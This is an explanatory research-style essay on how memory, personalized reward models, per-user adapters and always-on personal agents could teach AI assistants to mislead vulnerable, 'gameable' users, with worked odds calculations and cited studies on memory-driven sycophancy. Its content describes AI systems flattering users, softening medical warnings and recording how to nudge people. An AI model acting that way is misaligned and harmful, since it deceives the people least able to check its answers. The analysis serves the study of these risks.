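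Changes in who uses a service can carry over between rounds even when training scores each reply separately. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, people came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't, and the audience usually ended up consisting of a single type of user. In the 2% example, a similar shift could make a poor cue accurate enough for training to favor misleading the people who show it. When 5% of other users show the cue, only 17% of the people who show it are gameable, about half the required third. If 60% of the other users left and all the gameable ones stayed, that share would reach a third. A general assistant would be in serious trouble before losing that many users, but a small companion app might have an unusual audience from the start.

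Companies are interested in rewards that cover longer periods. Kuaishou wants its recommender to optimize long-term value directly, instead of using rules that link it to watch time. Cursor expects Composer to work for hours between messages, so users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Nie and colleagues list better training over several turns as an open problem. Rewards over longer periods could make a model more honest if the user eventually discovers the truth, as with code that breaks, but if the user never does, these rewards would increase what the model can earn by changing what that user wants.

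## What changes when an assistant remembers its user or has weights trained for that user?

A man who tells an assistant in March that nobody else understands him may not repeat it in June, when he asks about his blood-pressure tablets. An assistant without memory won't have that cue in June. Many assistants now keep notes about their users or look up past conversations, and add this material to the context before they reply, though all users still share the same weights. A company can also tailor training more closely to each user, by giving the reward model the rater's identity or by training a small set of weights for each user.

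### How does memory strengthen a cue?

The weaker cue in the 2% example is a remark that half of the gameable users and 5% of the others make. Its ratio is 10, which is below the threshold of about 25. Suppose the assistant also makes a note whenever someone asks it to make a medical decision for them, and that half of the gameable users and 10% of the others have such a note, a ratio of 5. If the remark and the note are independent within each group, their ratios multiply to 50, which is above the threshold.

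| Out of 100,000 users | Gameable | Others | Share who are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the remark | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| Have the note | 1,000 | 9,800 | 9% |
| Both | 500 | 490 | 51% |

Neither cue is good enough alone, but when both are present, misleading replies are rated about 10 points higher. Only a quarter of gameable users show both cues. Both appear in only about 1% of conversations, so if one reply in ten misleads, the company would need about 190,000 rated conversations to detect the difference.

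Real cues appear among both gameable users and others, but the note could be somewhat less reliable than this and still work. Among people who already make the remark, the note only has to be about two and a half times as common for gameable users as for the others.

Memory also makes a cue available more often. If someone makes the remark in one conversation in twenty, a model without memory can use it in 5% of his conversations, and a model with memory can use it in nearly all of the later ones. But storing the remark permanently would make the cue less reliable, because many users who aren't gameable might say something like this once, in a bad week.

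Notes about how a user reacted to earlier replies could be better evidence than either cue. When a company removes user IDs, the data no longer shows which ratings came from the same person. A note that someone prefers reassurance to warnings restores part of that information in plain text.

Training can use the notes only if they are in the training data. A company could use memory for live replies and remove it from the rated examples. This would help, but a model that had learned to soften its advice when a user sounded lonely might also do so after reading a note that describes the user as lonely.

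### Does memory make existing models more sycophantic?

After withdrawing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. OpenAI gave no figures, and the update combined several changes, so the report doesn't show what memory did by itself.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how much more often a model agreed with a user when it had the user's past conversations or a memory profile of the user.

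| Model | Increase with a memory profile | Increase with past conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 2% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 16% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Not significant | 25% |

Agreement generally increased, but GPT 5.1 was an exception. For some models, synthetic conversations raised agreement about as much as the user's real ones did, so part of the effect may come from having any earlier conversation in the context. But models didn't echo the user's perspective more unless the context helped them understand the user.

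Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate sycophancy from justified agreement. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for an invented persona and labeled in advance as making a valid or invalid claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching persona directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about math, science and coding slightly lowered the rate. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile added only about 4 points.

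Condensing a user's history into notes seems to contribute to sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with giving models the old chats, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Extracting memories from the chats substantially increased it. One possible reason is that a summary keeps a user's beliefs but drops the doubts or corrections that surrounded them.

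Different notes can lead to different errors. *PersistBench* (2026) tests notes that record strong beliefs, identity or claimed expertise, and asks neutral questions to see whether the model still mirrors them. A note that a man works in a pharmacy might lead a model to defer to his opinion of his own tablets. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests whether a model confirms things that aren't in its memory. For example, the man might write, "You told me last week that I could stop", and the model might agree that it had.

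### Did ratings teach models to use memory this way?

These results show that memory changes what finished models write, but not which part of training caused them to respond to it this way. Pretraining alone might be enough to cause it, since people usually adapt what they write to a reader they know. A company may also have trained the model on examples of personalized replies.

To find out what ratings contributed, a developer would have to test the same model before and after training on them. If $S$ is the rate of inappropriate agreement, the quantity to measure is

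$$(S_{\text{after, memory}} - S_{\text{after, none}}) - (S_{\text{before, memory}} - S_{\text{before, none}})$$

Suppose a profile raises the rate of sycophancy from 20% to 27% before training and from 25% to 32% afterwards. The profile adds 7 points both times, so training made the model more sycophantic but no more responsive to memory. A test for targeting would also have to compare notes typical of gameable users with notes typical of others, because a model that flatters everyone it has notes on isn't targeting particular users. The therapy-talk experiment comes close to such a test, since its model behaved well with nearly everyone before training and after it misled only users whose notes suggested they were gullible.

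Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about training. In three public collections of human preferences, they found that people favored validating replies more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The 14 models showed a similar pattern even without a user profile, and they could have learned it from ratings. They agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages that seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those that seemed most open to it. However, the AI grader's judgments of whether agreement was appropriate also depended partly on the user's openness, which may explain some of the difference.

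The preferences also differed greatly between groups of judges. For invalid claims about moral and personal matters, validating replies led by 23 points in Chatbot Arena, an open chat service where members of the public vote on replies, but trailed by 2 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. The conversations differed too, so the gap may not be due only to who was judging.

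The team did train a small Llama model, using AI judges with different scoring instructions. Instructions that favored values such as supportiveness and empathy produced 3 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that favored their opposites. The experiment had no user profiles, so it shows that a reward can teach a model to agree, but not that it can teach a model to agree more with users who have certain profiles.

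Ratings could strengthen a habit of misleading users with certain notes, even if they didn't create it. This could take less traffic than creating the habit, because those users would already be getting more misleading replies to rate.

### What would a personalized reward model learn from a gameable user?

When an assistant has memory, an ordinary reward model can still learn about the user only from text. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a personalized reward model takes the user as a separate input, so it can score the same reply differently for different users. The argument for personalization is that a single average of people's preferences serves them badly when they consistently want different things. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) traces this argument through a growing body of research.

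One such method is the Pluralistic Alignment Framework (PAL), which *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes. It represents preferences as lists of numbers and works roughly as follows:

1. The developer collects pairs of replies, and records which user chose which reply.
2. The model learns a few *prototypes* $p_1, \dots, p_K$, each representing a typical set of preferences.
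3. Each user $u$ gets weights $w_{u,k}$ that are never negative and add up to one. Mixing the prototypes in these proportions gives the user's *ideal point*, $a_u = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, p_k$.
4. A network turns each reply and its context into another list of numbers, $f(x,y)$. The reward is the dot product $r_u(x,y) = f(x,y) \cdot a_u$, which is larger when the reply is closer to what the user prefers.
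5. Training adjusts these numbers so that the reply each user chose scores higher than the one they rejected.

Suppose there are two prototypes, one that scores a frank reply about the tablets 2 points above a soothing one and one that does the reverse. If the lonely man chooses the soothing reply in eight of ten comparisons, the weights that best fit his choices are 85% for the soothing prototype and 15% for the frank one. The soothing reply then scores about 1.4 points higher for him, even if nothing he has written reveals that he is lonely. The woman who chooses it twice in ten gets the opposite weights, so the frank reply scores higher for her.

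Other users' data determine the prototypes, so a new user's choices only have to determine the mixture. A group as small as 2% of users might not get its own prototype, but its members may still be misled without one. Many people like a warm tone. If the warm replies in the data also tended to leave out warnings, the prototype for warmth would include that tendency, and people who wanted both warmth and the truth would get the same omissions as the gameable users.

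A user's ratings can also serve as a cue. In the 2% example, 90% of gameable users and 40% of the others approve of a misleading reply, so each thumbs-up for such a reply multiplies the odds that the user is gameable by 2.25. Four in a row multiply the odds by 25.6, which is just enough to pass the threshold without any cue from the user's text. Two are enough if the user has also made the remark that multiplies the odds by 10. A single thumbs-down divides the odds by six. But the user has to receive and rate misleading replies before the ratings can serve as a cue. If one reply in ten is misleading and the user rates 4.8% of them, the rate at Meta's public chatbot, it would take about 830 replies to collect four such ratings.

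A company can use a personalized reward model to rank replies or to train the policy. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes the second approach. It encodes a few of a user's comparisons as a list of numbers $z$, then trains a policy $\pi(y \mid x, z)$ that takes both the text and this list as input. Two users with identical conversations and notes can therefore get different replies. A tester who copied all the text a gameable user's assistant had read, but didn't have that user's $z$, could still miss the targeting.

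Removing user IDs makes such methods harder to apply. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that an earlier method, Variational Preference Learning, needs annotators' IDs during training. The paper aims to learn policies without IDs that developers can still steer toward different preferences, so anonymity may not remain an obstacle.

### Would separate weights for each user make matters worse?

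A company could go further and train an *adapter* for each user, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared model only when that person uses it. Williams and colleagues expect this to worsen the effects they found. They don't test this prediction, but the mathematics of pooling supports part of their argument.

In pooled training, other users' disapproval of misleading replies protects a gameable user unless a cue distinguishes him. His own adapter is trained only on his ratings, so the model doesn't need to identify him and no other ratings offset his. Any gain in his approval is then enough to reward a misleading reply. A safety penalty also has to be much larger to prevent this. In the 2% example, misleading replies have a 10-point lead where the better cue appears, and a 15-point penalty outweighs it. The gameable user approves of misleading replies 40 points more often, so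 with his own weights the same penalty would leave them 25 points ahead.

However, one person supplies very few ratings. By the statistical test used earlier, which is only rough for such small numbers, detecting a 40-point gap takes about 58 rated replies if one in ten misleads, and about 4,400 if one in a thousand does. For someone who receives 30 replies a day, this would take:

| Share of replies rated | If one in ten misleads | If one in a thousand misleads |
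|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 40 days | 8 years |
| 0.6% | 11 months | 67 years |

These figures assume that every reply is an opportunity to mislead him. If only one reply in a hundred were, the 40 days would become 11 years.

A user's feedback can also train his adapter to repeat a misleading reply only after the assistant has produced one. A service that sends a billion replies a day will produce a one-in-a-million reply about a thousand times daily, but a single user would wait about 90 years for it. It could appear sooner if the replies softened gradually or if he told the assistant what he wanted. A company could also start his adapter from a shared model that had already learned to please similar people, combining the larger dataset of pooled training with the closer fit of individual weights.

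With so few ratings, adapters might also mislead people who aren't gameable. Suppose a user who prefers honesty has rated 58 replies, six of them misleading. The misleading replies have about a one in six chance of getting the higher approval rate by luck. Since 98% of users are in this position, users misled by accident would outnumber gameable users by about eight to one. More ratings would tend to correct these errors. A penalty for moving away from the shared model would limit them, but it would also limit useful personalization.

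Training separate weights for each user would probably make misleading behavior more extreme once a model had learned it, but the model would learn it slowly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. The behavior would also be harder to find, because a company can test one shared model thoroughly but not millions of adapters.

Williams and colleagues describe personalization and backdoors as "two sides of the same coin". They point out that a user could train a model, deliberately or not, to behave harmfully only when it sees that user's profile. Training a separate adapter for each user would at least keep one user's votes from affecting other people's assistants. In *LLM Hypnosis*, by contrast, one user's votes changed a shared model for everyone. The company could also delete a bad adapter without retraining the shared model.

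Personalization is easiest to justify for preferences such as tone and length, because the user is the best judge of them and a thumbs-up is good evidence. The case is weakest when users can't check an answer or will regret it later. A company might therefore personalize style and keep a shared standard for accuracy and safety, although style is hard to separate from that standard when the softer reply also leaves out a warning.

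Williams and colleagues use Replika, an app that offers AI companions, as their example of personalization through feedback. They cite a 2024 interview with its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, as evidence that companies already retrain on users' feedback. This doesn't establish that Replika trains separate weights for each user, since an app can also pool users' votes to train a shared model.

They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to train on forms of user feedback. These include a man who wanted to kill the Queen and another who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot from Chai Research. Such cases can't show that feedback was the cause, because companion apps may attract more vulnerable users than other chatbots and their models may have had less safety training.

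### What do personal agents learn from their users?

By late 2026, Meta and OpenAI were both offering agents that stay with one user and act on their behalf. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Meta's agent, Muse, updates its notes every hour and reviews the day's conversations every night. Its instructions are to infer goals that users haven't stated and to record which prompts work on those users, with the example "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

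That example is harmless, but a note like this records how to influence someone, which makes it closer to a prediction of their ratings than a note about their personality would be. An agent also gets more feedback than a chatbot that waits for a thumbs-up. If it sent ten nudges a day and recorded whether the user acted on each, it would have 58 outcomes in under a week. Those records could fill much of the gap in data for an individual user, although acting on a nudge isn't the same as approving of a misleading reply.

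Muse's instructions also describe agents that "teach each other through shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. These lessons can include when nudges are most persuasive. Meta told TIME that it uses the lessons to improve the overall product and doesn't pass them directly from one user's machine to another's. That leaves open whether Meta trains weights on them, but the lessons might change how agents treat particular users even without such training. For example, pooled feedback could produce a written rule that lonely users respond well to reassurance, and any agent that received the rule could apply it immediately. TIME's account doesn't show that Muse has learned a rule like that or misled anyone with one.

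OpenAI's Dots agents "learn what matters to you", according to the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Each has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, as OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reported that they ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra model when they launched in September 2026. The use of an existing model suggests that users share the same weights and have separate notes and files, although it doesn't rule out adapters trained for each user.

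Personal material can also reach training through paid reviewers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. If reviewers also saw an agent's notes about a user, they might reward gentler and less candid replies when the notes made the user sound fragile.

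Users can read Muse's files and tell it to forget things, although the original message may remain in the chat. Deleting a note removes a cue from later conversations, but doesn't undo anything a shared model has already learned from it. If the same cue comes up again, the model can still act on it. With a personal adapter, the company would have to delete the note and also delete or retrain the adapter.
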